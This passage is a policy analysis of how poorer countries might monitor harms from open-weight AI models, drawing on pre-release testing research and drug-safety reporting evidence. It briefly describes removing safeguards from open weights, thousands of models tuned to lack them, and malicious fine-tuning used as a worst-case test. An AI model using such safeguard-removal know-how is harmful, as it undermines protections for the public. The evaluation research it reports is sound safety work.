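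Premise 3 is the weakest of the four, because its truth depends on who runs the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and is more concerned about highly motivated malicious users. A criminal with an altered model will keep it whatever the authorities announce, but a clinic has good reason to replace a model that recommends wrong doses. Premise 3 therefore seems roughly right about deliberate misuse but much less convincing about mistakes. The sceptic can still argue that the worst disasters are likely to be deliberate.

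### Testing and safeguards before release

One alternative to monitoring is to do more before the developer publishes the weights. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which the more evidence developers have that a model is safe, the more openly they may release it. Government AI safety institutes would set the risk thresholds and the testing methods.

Common standards matter because one cautious developer achieves little alone. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks at the time. Those benchmarks do not measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but there was no shared test to settle the question.

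Developers currently do little testing designed for open-weight models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for the American research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests largely suit closed models and fail to account for the distinct risks of open ones. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches and check whether developers used them on 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family's evaluation followed all four of the approaches labelled PE1 to PE4, and most followed none of them.

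The review measures what developers did and does not show how much harm better tests would have prevented. A sceptic can reasonably cite it as evidence that useful work is going undone. But it also shows that most developers have not yet done the pre-release tests that a country would be relying on.

In a separate paper, Casper and colleagues explain why a test designed for a closed model can mislead. A closed model usually runs behind filters that block harmful questions and answers, but anyone with the weights can switch such filters off. Casper also counts about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people have tuned specifically to lack safeguards. A realistic test must therefore include altered copies of the model.

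Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the method, "malicious fine-tuning", in which OpenAI's researchers deliberately trained the model to be dangerous. They concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models but did not substantially advance them, which contributed to the decision to release it.

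OpenAI was judging marginal risk, the amount that a release adds to the risk from models and other technologies that people already have. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), there is broad agreement that this is the right standard. However, small increases can add up when developers apply it to one release after another. If each of ten releases raised a risk by 10 per cent over the one before, each increase would look minor, but the risk would end up about 2.6 times as high as at the start. Marginal risk may also be different in a poorer country. The first model to work well in Hausa has no close alternative, so its benefits and risks there may both be larger than a test in English would suggest.

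Developers can also build in safeguards that are harder to remove. The most promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford that this could be more than ten times as effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. According to Casper and colleagues, one version of the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model but discarded many harmless documents. They also report that an attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering appears to work for removing a whole field of science but not for changing a simpler tendency, such as toxicity. Casper said in his talk that current techniques withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile training.

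Filtering the training data would not stop a model from giving the wrong dose of paracetamol. A model makes that mistake because it has learned too little about medicine or Swahili, and removing documents does not fix that. In a language with little text online, a filter that discards harmless pages could make the model worse.

Staged release looks more useful for everyday mistakes. Casper and colleagues describe how a developer can offer partial access to a model, watch for unexpected uses and revise its safeguards before publishing the weights. For example, a developer could first host a new model for a few Kenyan health services for three months. This is also monitoring, but it happens while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

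### What these tests leave out

Critics of the sceptical view reply that tests before release rarely cover the languages, uses and altered copies of models that matter in poorer countries. If they are right, premise 4 is doubtful, because spending money on such tests would leave much of the harm undetected.

The gpt-oss test supports them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and noted that it covered biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks (METR, 2025). These are sensible priorities for an American developer worried about catastrophe, but they do not cover harms such as wrong advice on storing vaccines.

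Developers also struggle to foresee what people will do with a general-purpose model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because what a model can do depends on its setting and the tools connected to it. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Harmless uses can be just as hard to predict. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. A developer on another continent is unlikely to test its model on cassava diseases.

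Altered copies are an even harder problem, because most of them do not exist when the developer runs its tests. When HelpMum tuned a version of Llama 3.1 to answer questions about vaccination, safety concerns rose from 3 to 15 in 100 answers. Meta could not have found those faults by testing its own model. Malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer tries to make the model dangerous as an attacker would, would probably have missed them too, because HelpMum wanted its model to be safe.

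The sceptic can fairly reply that some of the gravest risks depend little on language or place. A program that breaks into computers works as well in Kampala as in London, so English-language tests can protect people who speak no English. The sceptic can also ask for adapted models to be tested before their own release. HelpMum's two physicians rated 100 answers in each field, which a small organisation can do before it publishes a model or offers it to patients.

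### Who can order the tests

A country without AI developers also has nobody to give the order to. The EU is in a stronger position because its AI Act obliges the providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*). Kenya has no comparable law, and according to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, most of the capable open-weight models now come from China.

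Even a country with major developers may choose not to test their open models. The US government has set up a voluntary safety review for AI models before release, but Tech Policy Press reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, including those from American companies such as Meta.

Developers' promises are an uncertain substitute. Z.AI helped write the risk framework by Tse and colleagues, which emphasises precautions before release. Yet an evaluation described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* found Z.AI's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the best closed models in ability but far behind in safety.

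This reply also counts against premise 4, since a ministry cannot shift its budget to tests that it has no power to require. The sceptic can still say that Kenya benefits whenever the EU or the UK requires a test, because people everywhere download the same weights. Kenya could also influence those tests cheaply if a group of clinicians wrote a few hundred Swahili questions with model answers and offered them to developers and foreign safety institutes. Nobody would have to use them, but a developer that wants African customers might. Kenya has more power over adapted models, because a health ministry can require a local deployer to test its service before launch.

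### Defences that work whatever the model

Other sceptics would put the effort into making harms harder to cause, whether they come from an open model, a closed one or a person. The examples below include the facts authorities would need to design each defence well.

| Harm | Possible defence | What the authorities need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile-money fraud with a cloned voice | A delay on large transfers to new recipients | How much victims send, and to whom |
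| Attack on a ministry's network | Faster software updates and separate backups | Which systems attackers enter, and how |
| Wrong advice about a child's medicine | Dosing pictures on the packet and a free nurse line | Which medicines and mistakes are involved |

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 1,000 mobile-money scams a year, of which 150 use a cloned voice, including 50 that use one particular open-weight model. Stopping all criminal use of that model would prevent at most 50 scams, and fewer if the criminals switched to another. A one-hour delay on transfers above $50 to new recipients might give a fifth of all victims time to ring the relative who supposedly asked for money, which would prevent 200 scams. The mobile-money operator could apply the delay without knowing whether any of the voices were fake.

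The case for general defences is probably strongest in cybersecurity, where the authorities have some warning of what is coming. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. According to Hedlin, UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the gap in cyber capabilities was four to seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a broader range of abilities in December and put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

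That is not long for a government that takes a year to buy software. A cyber incident team without access to the best closed systems also cannot use the time in the way UK AISI has in mind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an example. Firefox's developers publish fixes to the browser's code before users receive the update, and GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, used such fixes to produce working attacks on six releases of Firefox. Updating government computers faster would shorten their exposure to such attacks, without anyone having to find out who had downloaded GLM.

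### The evidence that defences need

Critics reply that the authorities cannot choose defences sensibly without knowing which harms are growing. If the fraudsters notice the one-hour delay and start asking each victim for $20, the delay will never apply, and the operator will learn this only from complaints. In Premise 4, monitoring and defence compete for the same money, but in this example the defence depends on monitoring.

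The history of medicines supports this reply and extends it to testing before release. The US Congress learned what evidence to require before sale only after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. A sceptic will answer that this is a terrible way to learn, and that governments can foresee some AI risks without waiting for victims. That seems right for cyberattacks, which developers already test for, but less so for the many small mistakes that nobody has thought to look for.

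The sceptic's better answer is that a country can count harms without monitoring AI models at all. A financial supervisor already receives fraud complaints and can sort them by amount. It can adjust the delay without asking whether AI was involved or which model was used. This argument is largely convincing for fraud, because victims usually notice that their money is gone.

The sceptic's argument works less well for medical advice. A hospital may record more cases of paracetamol poisoning in children without anyone asking where the parents got the dose. The ministry might then spend months printing new packets, even though a phone call to one text-message service would have corrected the answer that caused most of the cases. The sceptic can still point out that new packets also help parents who got the wrong dose from a neighbour.

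## How many harms are reported, and what raises the number

If a text-message service tells parents the wrong dose, whether a ministry finds out depends on how many of the parents, nurses and doctors involved report it. Supporters of open reporting think enough of them will, advocates of a legal duty to report doubt it, and advocates of active searching expect little even from compulsory reports. Researchers have measured under-reporting of drug reactions for decades and tested ways to reduce it in trials, so this dispute has better evidence than most.

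### How much goes unreported

To measure under-reporting, researchers need a second count that does not depend on people choosing to report. For adverse drug reactions, they study a group of patients closely, for example by reading all the notes on a ward, and then check how many of the reactions they found had reached the official reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94 per cent of the reactions had never reached the system. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 per cent, so the share reported varied ninefold, from 2 to 18 per cent.

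Even serious drug reactions mostly go unreported. In general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95 per cent for all reactions and 80 per cent for the more serious ones, which is some sign that people leave out trivial reactions and report dangerous ones. But in hospitals about 95 per cent of serious reactions went unreported, and in 19 studies that each looked at a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was 85 per cent.

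Figures from poorer countries are harder to interpret. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023) gives Ghana's rate as 13 reports per million people in 2012 and 126 in 2018, but elsewhere puts the 2018 figure at 64. Both 2018 figures are much higher than the 2012 rate but below the usual target of 200. In Ho, a municipality of about 200,000 people, local records listed about 1,230 suspected reactions over five years, but only 36 reached the national centre. Almost all the others had reached the municipal health office from programmes such as school deworming, and the office had not passed them on. If it had, Ho would have met the target every year. The main problem in Ho was therefore the failure to forward reports rather than reluctance to make them, and one conscientious clerk could have fixed most of it.

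Kiguba, Karamagi and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,345 health workers in Uganda for *Recognition and reporting of suspected adverse drug reactions by surveyed healthcare professionals*, and estimated that they reported about 13 per cent of the drug reactions they suspected. Many of these reports went to a hospital superintendent or a district office. In the past year, 15 per cent of the workers had reported a suspected reaction, but only about 2 per cent had reported one to the national centre.

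The Ethiopian figures look much better, probably for the same reason. Hailu and Mohammed (2020), in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia*, reviewed 13 studies in which, on average, 47 per cent of health workers had seen a reaction and 42 per cent said they had reported one in the past year. These figures are self-reported, and a nurse who reported only one in twenty of the reactions she saw would still count as having reported. A third of the workers did not know how to report, and Hailu and Mohammed describe Ethiopia's contribution to the international database as very small.

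Compulsory reporting does not necessarily prevent under-reporting. Swiss law requires health professionals to report serious or previously unknown drug reactions. *Practice, knowledge and attitude of physicians and pharmacists* (Strobel, Stammschulte and Beeler, 2026) cites a study in which the reporting rate was 5 per cent for hospital admissions caused by drug reactions and 12 per cent for the deaths that followed in hospital. In the paper's own survey of 1,108 Swiss doctors and pharmacists, about two-thirds had learned of the duty in training, and a quarter had legal worries about reporting. A duty on individuals is unlikely to achieve much in Kenya if it achieves so little in Switzerland. A duty on deployers may work better, because a regulator can inspect one organisation's records far more easily than it can monitor thousands of nurses.

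### What these rates mean for detection

A low reporting rate does not always hide a harm, because the authorities need only a few reports to start looking. Suppose that a faulty chatbot harms 50 people, that each case has the same independent chance p of being reported, and that three reports are enough to draw attention, as in the common statistical rule. The chance of getting at least three is

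P = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ − 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹ − 1,225p²(1 − p)⁴⁸

where the subtracted terms are the chances of no reports, one report and two. If people report 6 per cent of harms, this is 1 − 0.045 − 0.145 − 0.226, or about 58 per cent. If they report 1 per cent, it is 1.4 per cent.

| Share of harms reported | Chance of three reports when 50 people are harmed | People harmed before the chance reaches 95% |
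|---|---|---|
| 18% (better studies) | 99.7% | 33 |
| 6% (median study) | 58% | 103 |
| 3% (Ho) | 19% | 208 |
| 2% (worse studies) | 8% | 313 |
| 1% | 1.4% | 628 |

A sixfold fall in reporting, from 6 to 1 per cent, cuts the chance of detection about fortyfold, because detection requires three separate reports. Both sides of the dispute can find support in Hazell and Shakir's figures, since voluntary reports would reveal this fault almost every time at the better end of their range and usually miss it at the worse end. As the last column shows, the reports do eventually arrive even at 1 per cent, but only after the fault has harmed several hundred people.

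The assumption of independence overstates the chance of three reports, because some clinics report and others never do. In a Ugandan trial described below, 56 per cent of health facilities sent no reports in about three years. If all 50 people attend one clinic, and the 44 per cent of clinics that do report account for the entire 6 per cent average, the chance of three reports drops from 58 to about 43 per cent. A harm confined to one district is therefore easier to miss than the same harm spread across a country.

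### Why people do not report

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies from 36 countries, more than a quarter of them African. It sorted the reasons for underreporting using a list that the British doctor Bill Inman drew up in 1976 and called the "seven deadly sins". "Ignorance", such as not knowing where to report or believing that only serious reactions count, appeared in 86 per cent of the studies. "Lethargy", which includes having no time, appeared in 85 per cent. Complacency, the belief that any drug on sale must be safe, appeared in just under half, and fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion appeared in a similar share. Not having a form to hand appeared in a third.

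These are percentages of studies, so they do not show how many health workers feel this way. In the studies that gave figures, an average of 38 per cent of respondents cited ignorance and 33 per cent cited lethargy. García-Abeijon and colleagues found little change since their 2009 review, which is discouraging given how much training regulators have offered since.

Researchers have studied patients much less. Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found only 13 studies, five of them from Africa. The most common reason for not reporting, found in ten of the studies, was a lack of knowledge, such as not recognising a reaction or not knowing that patients could report one. Some patients thought reporting was the doctor's job, or saw no point because they had stopped taking the medicine. Better-educated people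 were more likely to report in all three studies that found a link with education, and a study in Ghana found the same for people in towns. An open reporting channel will therefore tend to receive the fewest reports from poor rural users, who also have the fewest ways of checking what a chatbot tells them.

### What trials have achieved

*An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Figueiras et al., 2006) describes the best-known trial. It covered every doctor in the public health service in northern Portugal and randomly assigned areas to receive educational visits or not. The visits came with a reminder card and a reporting form. Doctors in the visited areas sent about ten times as many reports as the others, and about thirty times as many reports of unexpected reactions, though the second figure is very uncertain.

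Most later trials have found smaller effects. The table draws on *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance* (Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues, 2024), a review of the randomised trials, and on *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, an Israeli study of posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders. It also includes the largest African trial, *Adverse drug reaction reporting with the Med Safety app in Uganda* (Kiguba, Ndagije and colleagues, 2025), which used a smartphone app.

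| Trial | Size | Reports compared with the control group | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits, Portugal, 2006 | 1,388 doctors against 5,063 | 10 times as many | Strongest for 4 months, clear for 12 |
| Workshops, Portugal, 2012 | 1,034 doctors against 5,107 | 4 times as many | Followed for 20 months |
| Phone calls, same trial | 438 doctors against 5,107 | No clear difference | No lasting effect |
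| Group session and leaflets, Spain, 2015 | 2,120 doctors against 3,614 | 1.65 times as many | Followed for 8 months |
| Campaign, Israel, 2020 | One medical centre against two | 74 times as many during the campaign | Declined gradually afterwards |
| App, Uganda, 2025 | 184 health facilities against 183 | 1.73 times as many | Still present at 24 months |

The benefits of training usually fade. Cervantes-Arellano and colleagues pooled the workshop trials and found that the odds of a report were 17 times as high as in the control group after four months, 4 times as high after eight and 3 times as high after sixteen. In a German study, *Educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions (ADRs)*, reporting stayed above its old level for 16 months and then declined. A country that pays for training should expect to pay for it again within a year or so.

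In the most thorough review, *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (2024), Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues concluded with low confidence that a teaching session with a reminder card and a form roughly triples the number of reports. All 15 studies they included came from large hospitals in rich countries, and none counted false reports. The evidence was too weak to show whether fines, payments or government regulation made any difference.

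The Ugandan trial provides some of the missing evidence from poorer countries. Pharmacists trained two groups of health workers at HIV clinics, 2,464 people in all. Both groups received the same training, posters and reminders, but one also learned to use Med Safety, an app that sends reports straight to the national centre. That group sent about one report a year for every 790 patients on the main HIV drug, while the control group sent one for every 1,400. Reports came in at about three times the expected rate, which suggests that the training helped too, although the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

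The app made no clear difference to the reporting of serious reactions, which regulators most need to hear about. The rate was 22 per cent higher with the app, but the margin of error ran from 17 per cent lower to 78 per cent higher. Kiguba and colleagues suggest that health workers report serious reactions whatever method they have, but this is hard to reconcile with Hazell and Shakir's hospital figures, in which most serious reactions went unreported. Many of the serious reports in Uganda also lacked basic details, such as when the patient started the medicine. In a small trial in Laos, reporting increased tenfold with an app, but the trial compared just two hospitals over four months, so the difference may have had little to do with the app.

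Researchers have rarely tested feedback to reporters, although reporters ask for it. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes an earlier review in which feedback made up only about 5 per cent of the strategies tried. In the Swiss survey, 67 per cent of respondents wanted confirmation that their report had arrived, and 65 per cent wanted to know how often others had reported the same reaction. In Kiguba and colleagues' 2014 survey, only 5 of the 22 Ugandan health workers who answered the question had heard back from the national centre. A new AI channel could easily test the reply suggested earlier, which tells people how many others have reported the same service. It could send the reply to a random half of its reporters and compare how often each half reports again.

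The evidence for inviting reports from patients is weaker, since all the trials above involved health professionals. In the 2014 survey, though, health workers who had received a complaint from a patient in the past month had 19 times the odds of having suspected a drug reaction. This is partly circular, because the complaint and the suspicion often concern the same event, but it suggests that professionals notice many reactions only when a patient mentions them.

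The effect of a remedy that triples reporting depends heavily on the share of harms people already report. In the earlier example, it would raise the chance of detection from 58 to 99.7 per cent if people already reported 6 per cent of harms, but only from 1.4 to 19 per cent if they reported 1 per cent. A smaller increase, like the one in Uganda, would raise the chance from 58 to 90 per cent in the first case and from 1.4 to 6 per cent in the second.

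### What carries over to AI

Someone who follows bad advice from a chatbot may not notice the harm or connect it to the chatbot, whereas a patient who gets a rash after taking a new tablet can see the rash and has an obvious reason to suspect the tablet. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters that an AI harm must pass before it appears in a public database, from somebody detecting it to an editor judging it to be within the database's scope. If half of the cases that reached each filter passed it, fewer than 2 per cent of all cases would appear in the database.

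The drug figures leave out the earlier steps between harm and report, because the researchers had already identified the reactions. If one in ten people harmed by a public chatbot realise that the advice was wrong, half of those know that a machine wrote it, and 6 per cent of those send a report, then 0.3 per cent of harmed people report. Only the 6 per cent figure comes from evidence. At that overall rate, the chance of at least three reports from 50 harmed people is about 1 in 2,000, and about 2,100 people would have to be harmed before the chance reached 95 per cent.

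In this example, an app like Uganda's would raise the overall rate only to about 0.5 per cent, because most cases are lost before anyone thinks of reporting. Ending each message with a note that a computer wrote it and a number to text if something seems wrong could at best double the rate. The largest loss occurs because people don't recognise bad advice, and a public campaign to report more would do little about that. A clinic could recover some of these cases by asking every new patient whether she had followed any advice from her phone before coming in. The question takes a few seconds, and the clinician can judge the advice even if the patient could not.

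Reporting is much more promising for tools that professionals use. A nurse who checks doses with an AI assistant knows she is using one and can often tell when an answer is wrong, so her chance of reporting may be close to the drug figures. Her main obstacles are probably lethargy and fear of looking foolish, which training and feedback are meant to address. An open reporting channel therefore seems worth building first for health workers' tools, with active searching used for services that advise the public directly.

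### Why a raw count misleads

Even a well-used channel produces a number that is easy to misread. The number of reports depends on how much people use a system, how often it causes harm and what share of the harms they report:

reports = uses × harms per use × share reported

Suppose that a chatbot answers 10 million questions in its first year, that 1 answer in 10,000 causes harm, and that people report 1 per cent of harms. The authorities receive 10 reports. The next year it answers 40 million questions, 1 answer in 20,000 causes harm, and a radio campaign raises the share of harms reported to 2 per cent. The authorities now receive 40 reports, four times as many, although each answer is half as likely to cause harm.

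The counts in public databases also depend on how each database collects reports. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents at the time of their study, while the AI Incident Database held 1,460, although the two have a similar scope. The OECD's software groups news articles within a four-day window, so an incident that newspapers cover again a week later can be counted twice. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, and 123 named people had sent in 84 per cent of its submissions. If a few of the most active stopped submitting, its count would fall even if harms were just as frequent.

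*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether incidents drawn largely from the news follow the real trend. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and the distance their cars drove each year. The paper compares these collisions with the entries on self-driving cars in the AI Incident Database between January 2019 and February 2025. It gives this period as 85 months, though the dates span only 74. The state received up to 22 reports a month, while the database recorded at most four.

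The two series barely rose and fell together, which makes the gap in numbers matter more. Their correlation was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and allowing for delays of up to six months did not produce a significant match. When the researchers used the same rules to sort each month into a phase of risk, the two sources agreed 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. The match is likely to be worse for a vaccination chatbot in Kano, because newspapers follow self-driving cars in California about as closely as any AI system in the world.

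California's record also supports the case for legal duties, at least under favourable conditions. A few companies run the cars, each needs the state's permission, and a collision is hard to overlook. A deployer such as Jacaranda is more like those companies than like a Swiss doctor, but its failures are much easier to overlook than a collision.

The mileage figures are as valuable as the collision reports because both are needed to calculate a rate. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the cars drove much further. The rate per million miles therefore appeared to fall, although the decline was not statistically significant. Open-weight models have no equivalent measure of total use, so reports of harm from them can't be converted into a rate in the same way.

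### Two ways to read incomplete data

Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For example, an analyst might ask how many questions about a baby's fever, sent to PROMPTS from Kisumu, receive a dangerous answer each year. The analyst then estimates the trend in use separately from the trend in harm per use, and combines them:

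| | Use rising | Use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect those still affected |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating: keep watching | Receding: carry on |

The analyst records the question as unclassifiable if the evidence is too weak to choose a classification, for instance because estimates differ by more than a factor of 100.

The paper's main example concerns American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. After removing duplicates and general articles, it counts one such case in the OECD monitor in 2024 and three in 2025, which on its own would suggest a worsening problem. It estimates that these conversations grew from about 4 million to 12 million, while those in which the chatbot responded badly grew from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share of bad responses fell from about 60 to 33 per cent. The paper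 classifies the trend as mitigating, with a probability of 59 per cent, even though the total number of bad responses rose.

This clearly shows why use matters, but the conclusion depends heavily on one company's data. The researchers took OpenAI's own figures for how often users raise suicide and how often its models respond well, and applied them to every chatbot. The fall in harm per use therefore largely reflects the improvement OpenAI reported in its own models. No developer could publish such figures for a model running on a clinic's own server. A national estimate for open-weight models would usually be unclassifiable, but a single deployer that stores its messages can count both the questions it receives and the bad answers its model gives, so the practical course is to collect these figures one service at a time.

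Abraham and colleagues borrow from epidemic control, where governments had to act on COVID-19 before they had reliable counts. They describe six successive phases: no recorded cases, rare cases, rapid expansion, a steady level of uncontrolled harm, a steady level of controlled harm, and rare cases under control. Their statistical models failed to recover the true pattern for self-driving cars, so they want a panel of experts to choose the phase, using both the data and the panel's knowledge of where and how people use the system.

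A panel like this suits a country with little data, since a few nurses, engineers and mobile-money staff could meet every three months. But the evidence that it works is weak. The researchers acted as the experts themselves, and they had already analysed California's records, though they set them aside for the exercise. A fairer test would use people who had never seen the records.

### A measurement that would settle the dispute

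Hazell and Shakir collected figures on the share of known harms from medicines that people report, but nobody has yet measured this share for an AI service. The twelve-clinic scheme described earlier could do so with little extra work, because its reviewers already read a random sample of the assistant's answers and its nurses can report any answer that worries them.

Suppose that nurses in the twelve clinics ask 60,000 questions in a year, and that reviewers read 3,600 of the answers and find 18 dangerous ones. That suggests about 300 dangerous answers in all, so if the nurses reported 15 of them, the reporting rate was about 5 per cent. Because the sample is small, the true total could plausibly be between about 180 and 470, and the reporting rate between 3 and 8 per cent. These ranges make no allowance for similar questions within a clinic. The estimate would still be precise enough to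 distinguish a channel that works about as well as drug reporting from one that collects 0.3 per cent. Staff should count only the reports that nurses send before a reviewer phones them, because including later reports would inflate the rate.

The centre should also list the distinct faults that each method finds, because fifteen reports of one wrong paracetamol dose are less useful than three reports of each of five different mistakes. For every fault that appears more than once in the reviewers' sample, the centre would record whether nurses also reported it at least three times, and how many weeks earlier or later they did so. It would also record faults that nurses reported at least three times but the reviewers' sample missed, since the sample will miss some rare faults.

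The centre could test the remedies by giving a randomly chosen half of the other 68 clinics a reporting button, an hour's training and a reply to every report. The main result should be the number of serious or previously unknown faults reported, because the Ugandan app mostly added reports of mild reactions. A ministry could run a similar trial of a legal duty to report by making reporting compulsory in half of its new contracts with deployers and auditing the stored messages from both halves.

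A service that answers the public directly needs another method, because no nurse sees the replies. Its staff could pick 400 users at random each month, read the advice they received and phone them a week later to ask what they did. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys for harms that are too common or too private for individual reports. Surveys should work well for fraud, but they miss wrong advice that users never realised was wrong, so someone has to read the messages to find it.

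The ministry and the advocates on each side should agree in advance how to interpret the results. If ordinary reports reveal at least half of the repeated faults within three months, a poor country can reasonably put most of its money into the reporting channel. If they reveal fewer than one in ten, it should keep the channel running cheaply and pay clinicians to read messages instead.

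## Whether an international network can stand in for a weak national regulator

Trials like these need statisticians, clinicians and several years of steady funding, and a country such as Malawi may have little of this to spare for AI. Drug regulators in poor countries have the same shortage, and an international programme does part of their work for them. People who want a similar network for AI hope it could give a small regulator evidence and tools it could never produce alone. The record with medicines supports part of that hope. Malawi can use software and statistics produced in Sweden, but local clinics still have to submit the reports, and someone in Lilongwe still has to decide what to do about them.

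### How the WHO programme works

Ten countries, most of them rich, began pooling their reports of adverse drug reactions in the WHO's Programme for International Drug Monitoring in 1968. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has run its daily operations since 1978. In the 1990s, the only sub-Saharan members were South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, according to *Assessment of global reporting of adverse drug reactions for anti-malarials* by Kuemmerle, Dodoo and colleagues (2011). The programme now has more than 170 full and associate members, which cover about 99 per cent of the world's population, according to the centre's *The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*. Panajotovikj and Mestres, in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (2026), counted 42.4 million reports in the programme's database, VigiBase, at the end of 2025, and about 39.5 million after removing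 duplicates.

A nurse files a report on a paper form or through VigiMobile, a phone app. The report goes to the national centre, which the health ministry or another national authority sets up. Staff there check and code it in VigiFlow, a case-management program that Uppsala supplies, then send it to VigiBase. Uppsala's analysts screen the whole database with disproportionality analysis, read the cases behind the strongest results and tell the national centres what they found. A national centre can also search the worldwide reports itself with VigiLyze, another Uppsala program.

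Neither Uppsala nor the WHO can make a company change a label or stop selling a drug, so each country's regulator decides what to do with a signal. Some national centres can't act on reports either. Those in Morocco and the Democratic Republic of Congo handle reports of medication errors but have to refer them to a separate regulator for any action, according to *Evaluation of pharmacovigilance systems for reporting medication errors in Africa* (Sabblah, Seaneke and colleagues, 2022).

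Funding is split in a similar way. It is fairly secure at the middle of the network, but not in the parts that collect reports in poor countries. Uppsala Monitoring Centre describes itself as a self-funded, non-profit foundation with about 200 staff, working under an agreement between the WHO and the Swedish government. It earns its income largely by licensing its dictionary of medicines to drug companies, which need it to code their own reports. National centres depend on their governments and on donors.

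### What a small regulator can borrow

The most obvious gain is that pooled reports accumulate faster. Suppose a medicine causes an unusual reaction, and each of 15 countries receives one report of it every four months. A regulator working alone will wait about a year for three reports, while the 15 countries together will have three in about 24 days.

Members also get tools and training. WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification* describes a course in Entebbe in May 2025, where more than 50 Ugandan vaccine-safety staff learned to use VigiFlow and VigiMobile. Eritrea had a similar course that October. The software lets the drug regulator and the immunisation programme see the same record at the same time. Shared access would have helped in the Ghanaian municipality of Ho, where almost all the reports stopped at a local office.

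A regulator can also rely on another regulator's work instead of repeating it. In late 2025, Uganda was preparing to become the first country to roll out arPraziquantel, a children's version of a medicine for the parasitic disease bilharzia. At a workshop in Kampala, the WHO and a German regulator helped Ugandan assessors practise on the risk management plan that the European Medicines Agency had already approved. Reusing a plan saves a great deal of work, but bilharzia is rare in Europe, and the European assessors had not seen the tablets handed out in Ugandan schools. Uganda's regulator therefore still needs someone who knows which parts of the plan to change.

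Neighbouring countries can pool their regulators as well as their data. WHO shares its assessments of medicines with regulators through a collaborative procedure, and its list of participants (WHO, 2023) includes a single body for the Caribbean Community alongside national agencies from countries such as Burundi and Cabo Verde. The EU goes furthest. Its members share a database, which holds 31.2 million reports on nearly 17.9 million cases according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance*, and a committee that assesses the signals. A small member such as Malta therefore gets a considered judgement and a legal route for acting on it, whereas a small member of the WHO programme gets the data and some advice.

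*An Exploratory Bibliometric Analysis of African Pharmacovigilance Research Output Using SCOPUS* (Masuka, 2024) cites earlier findings that African governments often support drug-safety centres until their country joins the WHO programme, and that funding then slows. Programmes against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria have filled part of the gap and provide much of the centres' money.

### What African countries have sent

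Before October 2015, African countries had supplied 0.88 per cent of the reports in VigiBase. The share from the WHO's African Region was 0.9 per cent by August 2022 and about 1 per cent by October 2023, according to *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries*. Panajotovikj and Mestres give the latest figure, 1.6 per cent at the end of 2025.

These figures are not strictly comparable. The last leaves out reports on COVID-19 vaccines, and the WHO's African Region excludes Egypt and Morocco. The region's share seems to be rising, but it has about 15 per cent of the world's people and still sends only roughly a tenth of the reports it would if reporting matched population. After more than half a century of pooling, its share of reports is close to Africa's share of the OECD's AI incident monitor, which has no national centres.

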